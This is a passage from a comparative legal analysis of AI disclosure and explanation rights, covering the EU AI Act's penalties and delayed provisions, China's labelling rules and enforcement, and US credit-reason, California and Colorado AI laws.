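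The Act's penalties do not reflect the importance of an explanation. Article 99(4) lists the breaches that carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's turnover. The list includes Article 50 and the deployer's duties in Article 26, and it covers Article 13 through the general duties of providers. It omits Article 86, so Article 99(1) leaves the penalty for breaching that article to each country, which may choose fines, warnings or other measures. An employer that forgets the one-sentence notice therefore risks a fine in the millions, while one that sends the notice but refuses to explain the decision risks only the penalty its country has set.

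The gap is smaller where another law applies. Breaches of the GDPR's rights of access and explanation can bring fines of up to €20 million or 4% of turnover, more than the AI Act's maximum fine for a missing notice. The job applicants in the example lose out because they depend on Article 86 alone.

### What the amended Article 113 postpones

Under Article 113, the Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, with some exceptions. The amended text, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, delays the first three sections of Chapter III. These contain the rules on which systems are high-risk, the requirements for such systems (including Article 13), and the obligations of providers and deployers (including Article 26). They apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Annex III list and, as *Article 113 entry into force and application* shows, from 2 August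 2028 to AI in regulated products.

Article 50 is in Chapter IV, which is not on the list, so the general date applies to it. The chapter on penalties has applied since August 2025, except for fines on providers of general-purpose models. A separate rule in the Act gives older systems four extra months to meet the marking requirement. The Commission had proposed six months and the European Parliament three, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

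Article 86 is in Chapter IX, under "Remedies", which is also missing from the list of delayed provisions. On a literal reading, the right to an explanation has applied since 2 August 2026. The lawmakers evidently knew how to single out individual provisions, since they exempted Article 6(5), on the Commission's classification guidelines, from the delay. *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, warns companies to check the date of each obligation rather than assume that all of them have been postponed.

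But the right in Article 86 exists only for a "high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", and the rule that makes listed systems high-risk, Article 6(2), does not apply until December 2027. Until then, arguably, no such system exists in law and the right covers nothing. One could instead read Annex III without Article 6 and apply the right now to everything on the list, which plainly includes credit scoring. But the exemption in Article 6(3) is postponed too, so this reading has the odd result that people would have a wider right during the delay than after it.

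The registration of high-risk systems raises the same difficulty. It is in Section 5 of Chapter III, which the list also omits, yet a provider can hardly register a system as high-risk before any rule classifies it that way. The drafters probably expected that delaying the classification rules would also delay everything that depends on them. December 2027 is therefore the likelier date for Article 86, but this is an interpretation, and the CJEU could read the text literally. Someone refused a job today risks little by citing Article 86 alongside her other rights.

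For some systems the wait may be much longer, because under Article 111(2) the high-risk rules apply to a system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to Cuatrecasas, a provider that lawfully sells a single copy of a model before December 2027 can go on selling further copies without additional obligations as long as the design stays the same. A bank that buys such a scoring system in 2028 might never have to give its applicants the notice in Article 26(11). How often this happens will depend on whether retraining a model counts as a significant change of design, since lenders update their models regularly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The European Commission points out that the rule does not exempt systems from Article 50, so a chatbot from 2024 still needs its notice.

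### The dispute over the delay

The main defence of the postponement is that companies did not yet have what they needed to comply. The Act relies on harmonised standards, which are detailed technical specifications from the European standards bodies. A company that follows them can presume it meets the corresponding legal requirements. Without them, every provider would have to decide for itself what an appropriate level of accuracy means, and an authority might later disagree. In the proposal, published by the Council of the EU, the Commission said its consultations had revealed problems that could jeopardise the start of key provisions. Lawmakers separated the AI changes from the rest of the digital package and fast-tracked them because of the deadlines, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

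The Commission had wanted the rules to start six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards and other tools were available. Cuatrecasas reports that the Council and the Parliament rejected this in favour of fixed dates. Companies can now plan with certainty, but the duties will start in December 2027 even if the standards are late again.

EDRi and eight other organisations, including Amnesty International and AlgorithmWatch, opposed the delay in June 2026. They argued that better guidance and properly funded authorities would have solved the problem without changing the law. They also argued that the Commission had listened mainly to industry and had not robustly assessed the effects. They fear that the exemption for existing systems encourages providers to rush products onto the market before the deadline. That fear is well founded because a single early sale can exempt later ones,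 though a company that expects to redesign its system soon has less to gain.

The shortage of standards is a good reason to delay the requirements on accuracy, data quality and documentation, but a weak reason to delay the notice in Article 26(11). A bank needs no technical specification to write that an AI system helped to assess an application, and credit scoring is so clearly on the list that the bank does not need the classification guidelines either. A provider's instructions under Article 13 are harder to write without standards, and an explanation under Article 86 partly depends on those instructions. The lawmakers could have let the notice start in August 2026 and postponed the rest, but they postponed whole sections, including the notice.

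### What the loan applicant can demand in December 2026

Under the AI Act, the woman whose application the bank refused can expect a clear notice that she is talking to AI, by the start of the conversation, and an honest answer if she asks. The chatbot's maker owes her both, even if the chatbot is several years old. If there was no notice, she can complain to the national market surveillance authority, or to the Commission's AI Office if the same company made both the chatbot and the model behind it. The complaint may lead to a fine but will not reopen her application.

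The message refusing her needs no visible label because it is private. Unless it is very short, it should carry some kind of machine-readable mark. Since 2 December, this requirement has also applied to older systems. The mark would show that AI wrote the message, but not that AI assessed her.

She cannot yet use the AI Act to find out about the scoring system, because Article 26(11) does not apply for another year and Article 86 probably doesn't either. If her country has put the consumer credit directive into national law on time, the bank must tell her without being asked that it assessed her by automated processing, and she can request an explanation and a human review. If her country is late, she cannot simply rely on the directive against a private bank, because a directive does not by itself impose duties on private parties.

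In that case, the loan applicant can still use the GDPR. If the bank relied heavily on the score, she can ask how the system used her data and get an explanation she can understand. But the bank may answer that a loan officer weighed her file independently, so the decision was not automated. She would then have to persuade a data-protection authority or a court that the officer merely followed the score.

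## China's labelling rules and its separate duties to explain

China already had rules on labelling AI-generated content when the EU adopted the AI Act, and its regulator publicly punishes companies and users who leave the labels out. The right to an explanation comes from one sentence in a different law, the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021.

### From recommendation feeds to a national standard

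The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, developed the labelling rules in stages with other ministries. Rules from 2019 covered only audio and video, according to the Oxford China Policy Lab's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026). Four later sets of rules extended the duty to other content and to more of the companies that handle it.

| Rules | In force from | What they added |
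|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic recommendation provisions (2021) | 1 March 2022 | A platform that finds unlabelled synthetic content must label it before spreading it further |
| Deep synthesis provisions (2022) | 10 January 2023 | Companies whose tools generate content must mark it, and nobody may remove the marks |
| Generative AI measures (2023) | August 2023 | The same labelling duty for generative AI services |
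| Labelling Measures and standard GB 45438-2025 | 1 September 2025 | Detailed methods, and duties for platforms, app stores and users |

The recommendation provisions mainly regulate personalised feeds, search rankings and apps that dispatch jobs to workers. Their labelling duty, in Article 9, applies only once a platform has discovered unlabelled content (*Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, English translation by DigiChina, 2022).

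"Deep synthesis" is the Chinese legal term for using deep learning and similar techniques to produce text, images, sound, video or virtual scenes. The 2022 provisions introduced the two kinds of label that China still uses. All synthetic content needs a machine-readable mark, which Chinese law calls an implicit label. A visible or "explicit" label is required only if the content might confuse the public. Services must also verify their users' real names, as the consultancy Asia Growth Partners notes.

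The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) refer back to these labels. They also require providers to improve the "transparency" of their services, but that clause does not specify whether this means disclosing AI involvement or explaining results.

GB 45438-2025 turned the general duty into technical instructions, such as how large a visible label must be and how to write metadata into different kinds of file. OCPL describes it as China's first mandatory national standard on AI.

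### How the duties follow a video

Suppose a man in Shanghai uses an AI service to make a realistic video of an invented bank adviser recommending a loan. Under the Labelling Measures, reproduced in English in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), the service must put a visible label in the opening frames and around the player. Any copy he downloads must also contain the label. The service must record in the file's metadata that the content is synthetic, along with its own name or code and a reference number for the video. For a sound recording, it could use a spoken notice or the rhythm of "AI" in Morse code.

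Before listing the service's app, an app store must ask whether the app generates content and check its labelling documents. When the man posts the video on a platform such as Douyin, a short-video app, he must declare that AI made it. The platform then checks the file for itself.

| What the platform finds | What it must tell viewers |
|---|---|
| Metadata that identifies the video as synthetic | The video is AI-generated |
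| No such metadata, but the user declares it | The video may be AI-generated |
| Neither, but a visible label or other traces of AI | The platform suspects that the video is AI-generated |
| Nothing | Nothing |

Whenever the platform adds one of these notices, it also writes its own name or code and a reference number into the metadata. If the man uploads the original file, the platform can read the service's mark. If he uploads a screen recording instead, the recording lacks the mark, so the notice depends on whether he declares the AI content or the platform detects it. If he also crops out the caption, viewers may see no notice.

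He can also legally get a video without a visible label. Article 9 of the Measures lets a service supply one on request if its user agreement makes clear that he is responsible for labelling the content. The service must keep logs, including who received the file, for at least six months. According to the CAC's explanation, in Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*, he must declare the video and add a visible label before he publishes it. The metadata remains compulsory. OCPL gives the example of an artist who is willing to disclose using AI but does not want a large watermark across the picture.

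In China, platforms and ordinary users also have labelling duties, so a platform may still label content if the generating service omits the label or the user removes it. In the EU, both groups mostly fall outside the AI Act's labelling duties.

### Official results

In February 2026, Yu Yonghe, the head of the CAC's technology bureau, defended the design in an article translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*. Yu acknowledged that the industry considers digital watermarks more robust than metadata, but the CAC made watermarks optional because many small and medium-sized websites lack the technical ability to use them. To save platforms money, the metadata needs to record only the last platform that distributed a file. For the same reason, the rules do not require platforms to detect AI content, relying on users' declarations and any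 traces a platform identifies.

Yu also gave figures for the system's first four months:

- Major AI services, including Doubao and DeepSeek, had labelled more than 150 billion items.
- Major platforms, including Douyin and Weibo, had added notices to more than 220 million items.
- In a survey one month after the start, 76.4% of respondents had clearly noticed more labels.

These are official claims that Yu calls preliminary. The first two figures show that companies are labelling a very large amount of AI content, but not what share of it carries a label. The ratio of 220 million to 150 billion, about 0.15%, is not a detection rate, because people never post most of what a chatbot writes for them. Calculating a detection rate would require the number of AI-generated items on the platforms, which Yu does not give. Most of the 150 billion were probably chat replies or other output that stayed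 inside the app, since the services supplied only about 1 billion labelled files.

The survey came from the secretariat of the committee that wrote the technical guidance for the labels, and Yu gives neither its sample size nor its method. Sixty percent of respondents thought the labels helped them recognise AI content, but the survey did not test whether they could recognise it.

### Enforcement and spot checks

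Ten days after Yu's article, the CAC announced penalties against 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 items in a campaign against unlabelled AI content (TechNode, 2026). Li (2026) calls this the first major enforcement action the regulator had disclosed since labelling became mandatory. In March the CAC told 12 large platforms to test and improve their tools for labelling content (Yicai Global, 2026).

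The regulator then turned to companies that generate content. In April it found that three ByteDance products had failed to label AI content effectively: the video editor Jianying, the character app Maoxiang and the image and video generator Jimeng. Local authorities summoned the operators, ordered them to fix the problems, issued warnings and penalised the staff responsible (Jiang, 2026, *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps*). Two months earlier, Yu had written that the main platforms largely complied, and had named ByteDance's chatbot Doubao among the services that label their output. Both accounts can be true, since a company can evidently label its chatbot's replies properly and neglect its other products.

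A broader campaign against misuse of AI began in the same month. In its first phase, authorities dealt with more than 14,000 AI products, according to HKCNA's *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象 已查處賬號4.9萬餘個* (2026), a Hong Kong news agency report. By early September, authorities had removed 5.61 million items in the second phase and acted against 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) lists the targets as false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation and content that harms children. These totals do not separate content that only lacked a label from content that would have been illegal even with one.

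Nobody appears to have audited the system independently, but there have been spot checks. After the February campaign, a researcher from the newsletter ChinaTalk still found many unlabelled AI videos on the social media app Xiaohongshu (Rednote). OCPL reports clearly AI-generated videos without labels there and on WeChat in early June. These checks cannot measure how often labels are missing, but they show that unlabelled videos are easy to find even after repeated campaigns.

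OCPL describes several obstacles to enforcing the labelling rules. Tools that remove visible labels are sold on the shopping site Taobao and are free on GitHub. Jimeng gives paying subscribers images without the visible watermark. ByteDance's video service for foreign markets adds no watermark by default, and people in China can reach it through a VPN. The volume of content is also an obstacle, since people upload more than 130 million videos a day to the Chinese internet. A campaign that clears 960,000 items in two months covers the equivalent of less than 1% of one day's uploads.

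Detection software can also wrongly flag human work as AI-generated. Xiaohongshu receives roughly 9 million posts a day. If people wrote 8 million of them without AI and the platform's software wrongly flagged 1% of those, it would mislabel 80,000 posts a day. The real error rate is unknown, and China has no binding standard for it, but OCPL reports that wrongly flagged writers often complain and that some digital artists now livestream their drawing to prove that they are human.

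### A wrongly flagged post

In one of these disputes, a court required an explanation. A user named Tang posted a text of just over 200 Chinese characters about holiday jobs and learning to drive. The platform decided it contained unlabelled AI content, hid it and barred Tang from posting for a day. Tang denied using AI, appealed to the platform without success and sued.

The judgment is in the Beijing Internet Court's *涉人工智能典型案例* (2025), a collection of eight model cases on AI. The court accepted that the platform could check for AI content and act on what it found, because its community rules were part of its contract with Tang. Normally a user should provide initial evidence of human work, such as a draft or source file. But someone who types a short answer straight into an app has no draft, so the court did not expect one from Tang. Since the platform controlled the detection tool and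 the decision, it had to provide evidence or an explanation.

The platform failed to do this. It showed that it had filed its algorithm with the regulator, but the court could not establish how the filing related to Tang's post. The platform also said that a human had reviewed the text for very obvious signs of human emotion, a test the court found unscientific and unconvincing. The court ruled that the platform had breached its contract and ordered it to restore the post and delete the record of the violation. The platform appealed but later withdrew the appeal.

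The case shows that a labelling rule can create decisions that need explaining. Article 6 of the Labelling Measures, which had not yet taken effect when the dispute arose, requires only a notice that the platform suspects content is AI-generated. The platform hid the post and silenced its author under its own rules. The ruling has limited authority, however. China IP Law Update's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing* notes that model cases guide other courts without binding them, and that those the Supreme People's Court has not itself selected, such as Tang's, may carry less weight. The duty to explain came from a contract, so it would not automatically help someone turned down by a bank or public authority.

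### Where the duties to explain are

The general right to an explanation is in Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law. According to the English text in Prighter's *Rules for Handling Personal Information*, automated decision-making must be transparent and fair, and companies may not use it to charge people unreasonably different prices. Companies must let people refuse personalised marketing or receive a version that does not use their characteristics. If automated decision-making significantly affects someone's rights and interests, they can demand an explanation and reject a decision made only by automated means.

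The word "only" appears in the right to reject a decision but not in the right to an explanation, so a Chinese applicant might get an explanation even if a loan officer took part in the decision, which the GDPR does not guarantee. But Article 73 of the Chinese law defines automated decision-making as the use of computer programs to assess people's habits, interests or economic, health or credit status "and make decisions". A bank could reply that its program merely advised the officer, and it is unclear from the wording whether the applicant would then have a right to an explanation.

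Article 16 of the recommendation provisions also requires an online service to tell users that it uses recommendation algorithms and to publish their basic principles, purposes and main operating mechanisms. Article 17 requires it to let users switch off personalised recommendations and delete the tags it has attached to them, and to give them an explanation if an algorithm has a major influence on their rights and interests. A company that refuses to correct a breach of either article can be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The published principles are a global explanation. A user could learn from them that a shopping app considers past purchases, but not why it showed her a particular loan offer.

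Services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must make an algorithm filing with the regulator within ten working days of starting. The filing includes the type of algorithm, its field of use, a self-assessment report and the information the service intends to publish. The regulator issues a filing number, which the service must display with a link to the published information. Providers must also keep network records and give inspectors technical and data support.

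Whether an algorithm must be filed depends on its influence on the public rather than the harm it could do to an individual. A news feed must be registered, but a bank's internal scoring model probably does not have to be, although its decisions may matter far more to the people it scores. The EU chose which systems to register largely by their possible effects on people's safety and rights. For automated decisions that use personal data, Chinese law requires the company to carry out its own assessment beforehand. According to Baker McKenzie's *Artificial Intelligence, Profiling and Automated Decision Making*, the company must keep the records for at least three years. China Justice Observer notes that the law does not specify whether or how far companies must publish these assessments.

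Courts have treated filing differently depending on what they had to decide. Beijing Review (2026) reports that a Hangzhou court did not hold a developer liable for false information from its chatbot, partly because the developer had filed its model, completed a safety assessment and informed its users. Filing was relevant because the question was whether the developer had taken enough care. Filing did not help in Tang's case, because the court wanted to know why the software had classified a particular text as AI-generated.

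### Little use of Article 24

Liu and Zhao (2024), both on the staff of a Shanghai court, find in *算法解释规则的司法续造与审查* that the right to an explanation is vague and that courts review it inconsistently. They propose that judges reviewing an explanation of an algorithm ask in turn whether the effect on the person was significant, whether the content of the explanation was lawful and reasonable, whether it was detailed enough for the context, and who is liable if it was not. China has no equivalent of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment to settle these points nationwide.

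In a case about a hotel booking, the Guangzhou Internet Court treated the right to an explanation as one of several that support people's basic rights to be informed and to decide. According to the National Law Review, a person must first ask the organisation that holds her data for an explanation and can sue only if it does not comply.

Wang (2026), in *China*, a survey of automated decisions in public administration, argues that Article 24 covers public authorities as well as companies, but no citizen has yet sued the government over an automated decision. In 2022 officials in Henan province misused the health-code system, which gave everyone a red, yellow or green code during the pandemic. They assigned red codes to people planning to protest over a banking fraud so that they could not travel. After a public outcry, a few low-ranking officials were demoted. The people affected could see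 the colour of their codes and knew that a system had produced it, but they needed the reason for the change and an institution willing to act on it.

The state has also done more to specify labels than explanations. The labelling standard, GB 45438-2025, is compulsory, whereas the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Security requirements for automated decision making based on personal information* (2025), in force since October 2025, is only a recommendation.

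### Protection from deception or control by the state

Chinese officials present labels partly as protection for the public, and real cases support this. In 2024, videos with an AI imitation of the voice of Lei Jun, head of the electronics company Xiaomi, attracted more than 120 million views. In January 2025, many people shared an AI-generated picture of a child under rubble after an earthquake in Tibet. A clear label could have helped viewers in both cases without requiring them to trust the government's judgement of what is true.

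But the CAC also wants to know who generated content and where it came from, and the rules help it find out. Investigators who obtain a file with its metadata intact can identify the service and the reference number. They may then be able to use the service's records to find the account and the verified name behind it. Article 12 of the Labelling Measures directs services to share labelling information to help prevent and combat crime. The idea of harm behind these powers is broad. The recommendation provisions order services to promote "mainstream value orientations", and the regulator that checks labels also has unlawful content deleted. Yu describes the aim as a "clean and upright" cyberspace.

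The system is less useful for tracing people than this suggests. Metadata is easy to remove, watermarks are optional, and the record of earlier platforms need not be kept. A state that cared only about tracing would probably not have accepted those savings. Police also managed without the new rules in March 2025, when a user published an AI-written rumour about a celebrity's gambling losses. They identified the user within four days and imposed eight days' detention.

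Each reading is therefore right about part of the system. The visible label gives viewers information that would be useful under any government. The metadata, logs and real-name rules mainly help the authorities, who could use them against a fraudster or a critic. The EU also requires hidden marks, so requiring them does not in itself amount to state control. It matters more whether a court or another independent body can check how officials use the information, and the Henan case gives little reason for confidence that one can.

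### What the loan applicant could ask for in China

If the woman's bank were Chinese, the chatbot's refusal message should carry a visible label in or beside the text, because China's rules cover chatbots that might mislead the public. Inside Privacy (2025) gives chatbots as an example of services that must add such a label. EU law does not require a visible label on a private message like this one.

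She would not learn from the label that a scoring system had assessed her. Article 24 requires automated decisions to be transparent, which arguably includes telling her, but it does not expressly require a notice. If she suspected that a system was involved, she could ask the bank to explain the decision. She would have a good argument that a refused loan significantly affects her interests, and the legal definition of automated decision-making expressly mentions credit status. If no human had taken part, she could also reject the decision, though Article 24 does not guarantee that a loan officer will then approve her application or even reconsider it.

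She would have to ask the bank before going to court. If it told her only that her "overall score" was too low, she could argue that this was no explanation. Tang's case might help her persuade a judge that whoever controls the software should account for its result. But no binding rule entitles her to know the main factors or the balance that would have changed the decision.

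## American law and proposals

The United States has no general law comparable to the GDPR or the AI Act. But half a century ago it gave people a right to know why a lender refused them credit, long before any country required chatbots or AI-generated images to be identified as AI. American requirements to disclose AI involvement come almost entirely from the states.

### Reasons for refusing credit

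The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits discrimination in lending. In 1976, Congress amended it to require lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons. Congress expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain refusals, and it wanted applicants to learn what they could correct. BEUC and Vredenburgh make similar arguments about algorithms.

Regulation B, which implements the Act, gives a lender 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. The lender can state its reasons at once or tell her that she has 60 days to ask for them. The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. A lender breaks the rule if it says only that she did not meet its internal standards or reach the pass mark in its scoring system.

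A lender's duty to explain a credit denial applies whether a loan officer, a points table or a neural network refused the applicant, so lenders cannot avoid it by arguing that a human made the final decision. But Regulation B does not require the lender to disclose that it used software, so an applicant can receive an explanation without being told that AI was involved.

The official commentary on the regulation describes how a lender can derive reasons from a scoring system. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average, either for all applicants or for those who scored at or just above the pass mark, and list the factors on which she fell furthest short. The choice of average can change the order of the factors, as in the earlier scoring example, so two lenders with the same formula could lawfully give the same person different reasons.

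According to the commentary, a lender must name the factors it actually scored, such as the age of an applicant's car, even if the applicant would not see what they have to do with repayment. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her. American credit law thus requires true reasons but not the justification that Selbst and Barocas, and Vredenburgh, consider more important.

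The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers the data behind a decision. If a lender refuses an applicant because of a report from a credit agency, it must name the agency and tell her that she can get a free copy of the report and dispute errors. If it used a credit score, it must also give her the score, the range of possible scores and normally up to four key factors that lowered hers. She can then check, for example, whether she really missed a payment listed in her file.

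In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces both laws against many lenders, issued a circular on complex algorithms. It said that a lender still had to give specific reasons even if its own technology was too opaque for it to identify them. A second circular in 2023 warned lenders against ticking the closest reason on the government's sample form. For example, if a lender cut someone's credit limit because of where she shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

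The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). Its stated policy was not specific to algorithms. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the CFPB considered guidance unlawful if it went beyond the statute, and would bring back even lawful guidance only if it was necessary to reduce compliance burdens.

The circulars interpreted an existing duty, so a bank that uses a neural network still owes its applicants specific reasons. Their withdrawal removed a clear official statement that complexity is no defence, and lenders may now see less risk in giving vague reasons. In the EU, the equivalent statement is in the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment, which no agency can withdraw.

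### Marks without labels in California

California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942) took effect on 2 August 2026, the same day as the EU's disclosure rules. Lawmakers had postponed it from January to match the European date, according to the National Law Review. The chairs of the EU working group on marking called the two sets of rules "aligned" in a California State Senate press release, *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026).

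They became less aligned within two months. The law originally required providers to embed a machine-readable mark in AI-generated images, audio and video, and to offer users an optional visible label. An amendment, SB 1000, took effect on 30 September and removed the requirement to offer the visible label, according to the bill's page on CalMatters (2026). It also removed the threshold of one million monthly users, so the law now covers any generative system publicly accessible in California.

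The mark must state the provider, the system and its version, the time, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. Cropping, resizing, colour correction and removing background noise do not count as alterations. These exclusions avoid many of the borderline cases that troubled the drafters of the EU Code. The law does not cover text, so a refusal letter or chatbot reply needs no mark.

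Providers must also offer a free public tool that reads the marks. The tool must accept uploaded files and links, and it may not reveal personal information unless the person concerned has agreed. A provider can send users to another company's tool if that tool can read the provider's marks.

*SB 1000* (2026), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, reports the sponsor's case for dropping the visible label on the grounds that labelling some content implies that those items are suspect and everything else is authentic, when neither may be true. It also describes a three-step plan to mark AI content, mark a large share of genuine content, and show people both kinds of information on the platforms they use.

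| From | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Providers | Embed marks and offer a tool that reads them |
| 1 January 2027 | Platforms with over two million monthly users | Detect standard marks and show users what they record |
| 1 January 2027 | Websites that offer AI models for download | Not knowingly offer systems that lack the marking feature |
| 1 January 2028 | Makers of cameras and recorders | Embed a mark of origin by default, with a choice for users |

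The amendment that added the last three rows requires platforms to let users view or download this information instead of removing it, according to CalMatters' summary, *AB 853* (2025). The legislature was considering another bill, AB 2713, to revise the platforms' duties when Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) appeared in August.

The duty on camera makers, which has no equivalent in the AI Act, should help to rebut false claims that a genuine recording is AI-generated.

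Until January 2027, however, someone in California who sees a deepfake in her feed may get no notice unless she suspects it and checks it with the right tool. From then on, she will depend on the platform to notify her, but small websites need not do so, and platforms will have nothing to detect in copies that have lost their marks. The sponsor's objection could also apply to the platforms' notices, since users who see them on some posts may conclude that the others are genuine.

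Morgan Lewis reports that state authorities can seek $5,000 per violation and that each day counts as a separate violation. If a court counted one violation a day, a provider that offered no tool for a year would owe $1,825,000. Individuals cannot sue under this law.

### Chatbot notices

States regulate chatbots more narrowly than the EU does. A 2018 California law prohibits using an undisclosed bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Utah requires businesses to answer truthfully when a consumer clearly asks whether she is talking to AI, and requires certain licensed professions to disclose AI use unprompted in riskier conversations. California and New York have separate laws on AI companions, which in some cases require a reminder every three hours that the companion is AI. These laws concentrate on deception, sensitive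 advice and emotional attachment, which were among the harms Walsh described in 2015.

### Colorado's change of course

In 2024, Colorado became the first state to pass a comprehensive AI law. It required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems, and also required disclosure, explanation and record keeping. Governor Jared Polis signed it but called it a "complex compliance regime" and asked legislators to simplify it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). On 14 May 2026 he signed its replacement, which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

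| Matter | 2024 act | Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Duty of reasonable care | No new duty, but existing discrimination law applies |
| Risk management and impact assessments | Required | Not required |
| Notice that a system will influence a decision | Required | Required, but a prominent public notice is enough |
| Account after a refusal | Principal reasons, and how the system contributed | Plain-language description of the decision and the system's role, within 30 days |
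| Human review | If technically feasible | "To the extent commercially reasonable" |
| Notice that a chatbot is AI | Required unless obvious | Not required |

The new law covers automated technology that "materially influences" decisions on matters such as jobs, housing, loans, insurance and public benefits. The system's output must be more than a minor factor and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. Like Article 86 of the AI Act, the law can therefore apply even when a human makes the final decision.

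A person the bank refuses can ask for the system's name, version and developer, and for the types and sources of personal data it used. She can also have factual errors corrected, but the bank does not have to correct a score or prediction. Anyone who reviews the decision must have authority to overturn it, must look at the primary evidence, and may not simply default to the system's output.

The reviewer must also have access to the principal factors behind the output, but the law does not expressly entitle the refused person to them. A company could tell her that software ranked her application and that the ranking led to the rejection, without telling her what lowered her ranking. The attorney general must adopt rules on the content of these accounts by 1 January 2027, and could require more detail. But companies may withhold trade secrets if they tell her they have withheld something.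 Nobody weighs her interest against the company's in each case, as an authority or court must under the GDPR.

Supporters wanted a law that businesses could follow. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) describes broad support from both parties, and Davis Wright Tremaine regards the old risk-management duties as burdensome. A reasonable argument for the change is that notice, correction and human review all reach the refused person directly, whereas she would probably never see an impact assessment.

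In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), the digital rights group EPIC criticises the removal of the duty of care, the risk programmes, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general. It adds that many industries likely to use the AI systems the law covers are exempt, and that individuals cannot sue. The exemptions cover insurers that comply with a separate Colorado law on algorithms, and much of health care.

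EPIC's criticism is strongest for wrongs that can be detected only by comparing many files. Lender 2 in the earlier example approved one group less often than another with the same finances. The 2024 act would have required it to assess its system for foreseeable discrimination. Under the new law, it can send every refused applicant an accurate explanation without anyone calculating the difference in approval rates. Companies must keep records for three years, but only those reasonably necessary to show compliance, such as version numbers and change logs, and these need not include every applicant's scores.

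Enforcement also looks limited. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 the attorney general must normally give companies 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first financial year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time post.

The start date for enforcement is also uncertain. In April 2026 xAI sued to block the 2024 act, and the federal Justice Department moved to intervene. The state attorney general agreed to pause enforcement, and the court extended the pause to any law replacing the act. The pause lasts until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. EPIC notes that the new law drops many of the provisions xAI objected to, so some or all of xAI's claims may be moot.

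### California's privacy rules on automated decisions

California has a similar combination under its consumer privacy law. From 1 January 2027, new regulations require companies that use automated technology for significant decisions, including those on lending, housing and jobs, to notify people beforehand. On request, companies must also explain the system's logic and how they used its output to reach a decision about the person. People can also opt out, though a company often need not allow this if it offers an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision.

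This explanation comes closer to giving reasons than Colorado's does. But the regulations apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A company falls outside them if someone who understands the output considers it along with other relevant information and has the power to change the result. This limit is much like the one in the GDPR, which Colorado has largely avoided. California's privacy law also excludes much of the data that banks hold on loan applicants, because federal financial law covers it.

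### Proposals in Congress

In 2023, Senators Brian Schatz and John Kennedy proposed a federal duty to label AI content and chatbots. The COPIED Act, introduced in the Senate in 2024 and again in 2025, would direct the government to develop standards for marks and would prohibit removing them for deceptive purposes. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, first introduced in 2019 and most recently in 2025, would require large companies to assess the effects of systems they use for critical decisions and send summaries to the Federal Trade Commission. It is the closest federal equivalent to the requirements Colorado has just dropped. None of these bills has become law.

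In 2026 Congress concentrated on catastrophic risks and on overriding state laws. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. These include California's law on summaries of training data and part of its SB 942, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026). A federal agency would write voluntary standards for marking content instead.

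State laws on the use of AI would survive, so the notices and explanations Colorado requires would probably remain in force. The draft would therefore weaken disclosure more than explanation. Disclosure is an odd area in which to remove state law. A single national rule for marks makes sense because pictures and videos cross state borders at once, but a voluntary standard isn't a single rule. There is some reason to doubt that every company would follow one, since xAI and Midjourney, both American, have not signed the EU Code's section on marking.

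Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports objections from safety groups. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called overriding state laws a "generational mistake", arguing that states have acted when Congress has not. On 23 July, Obernolte and Representative Scott Franklin introduced a related bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would require model cards, audits and incident reports from advanced AI developers. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) says the bill's sponsors want to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

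Senators were negotiating a broader draft in September. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the bill would impose a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models, let the government block the release of unsafe ones, and override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published a text, so it was unclear whether the bill would override laws like Colorado's.

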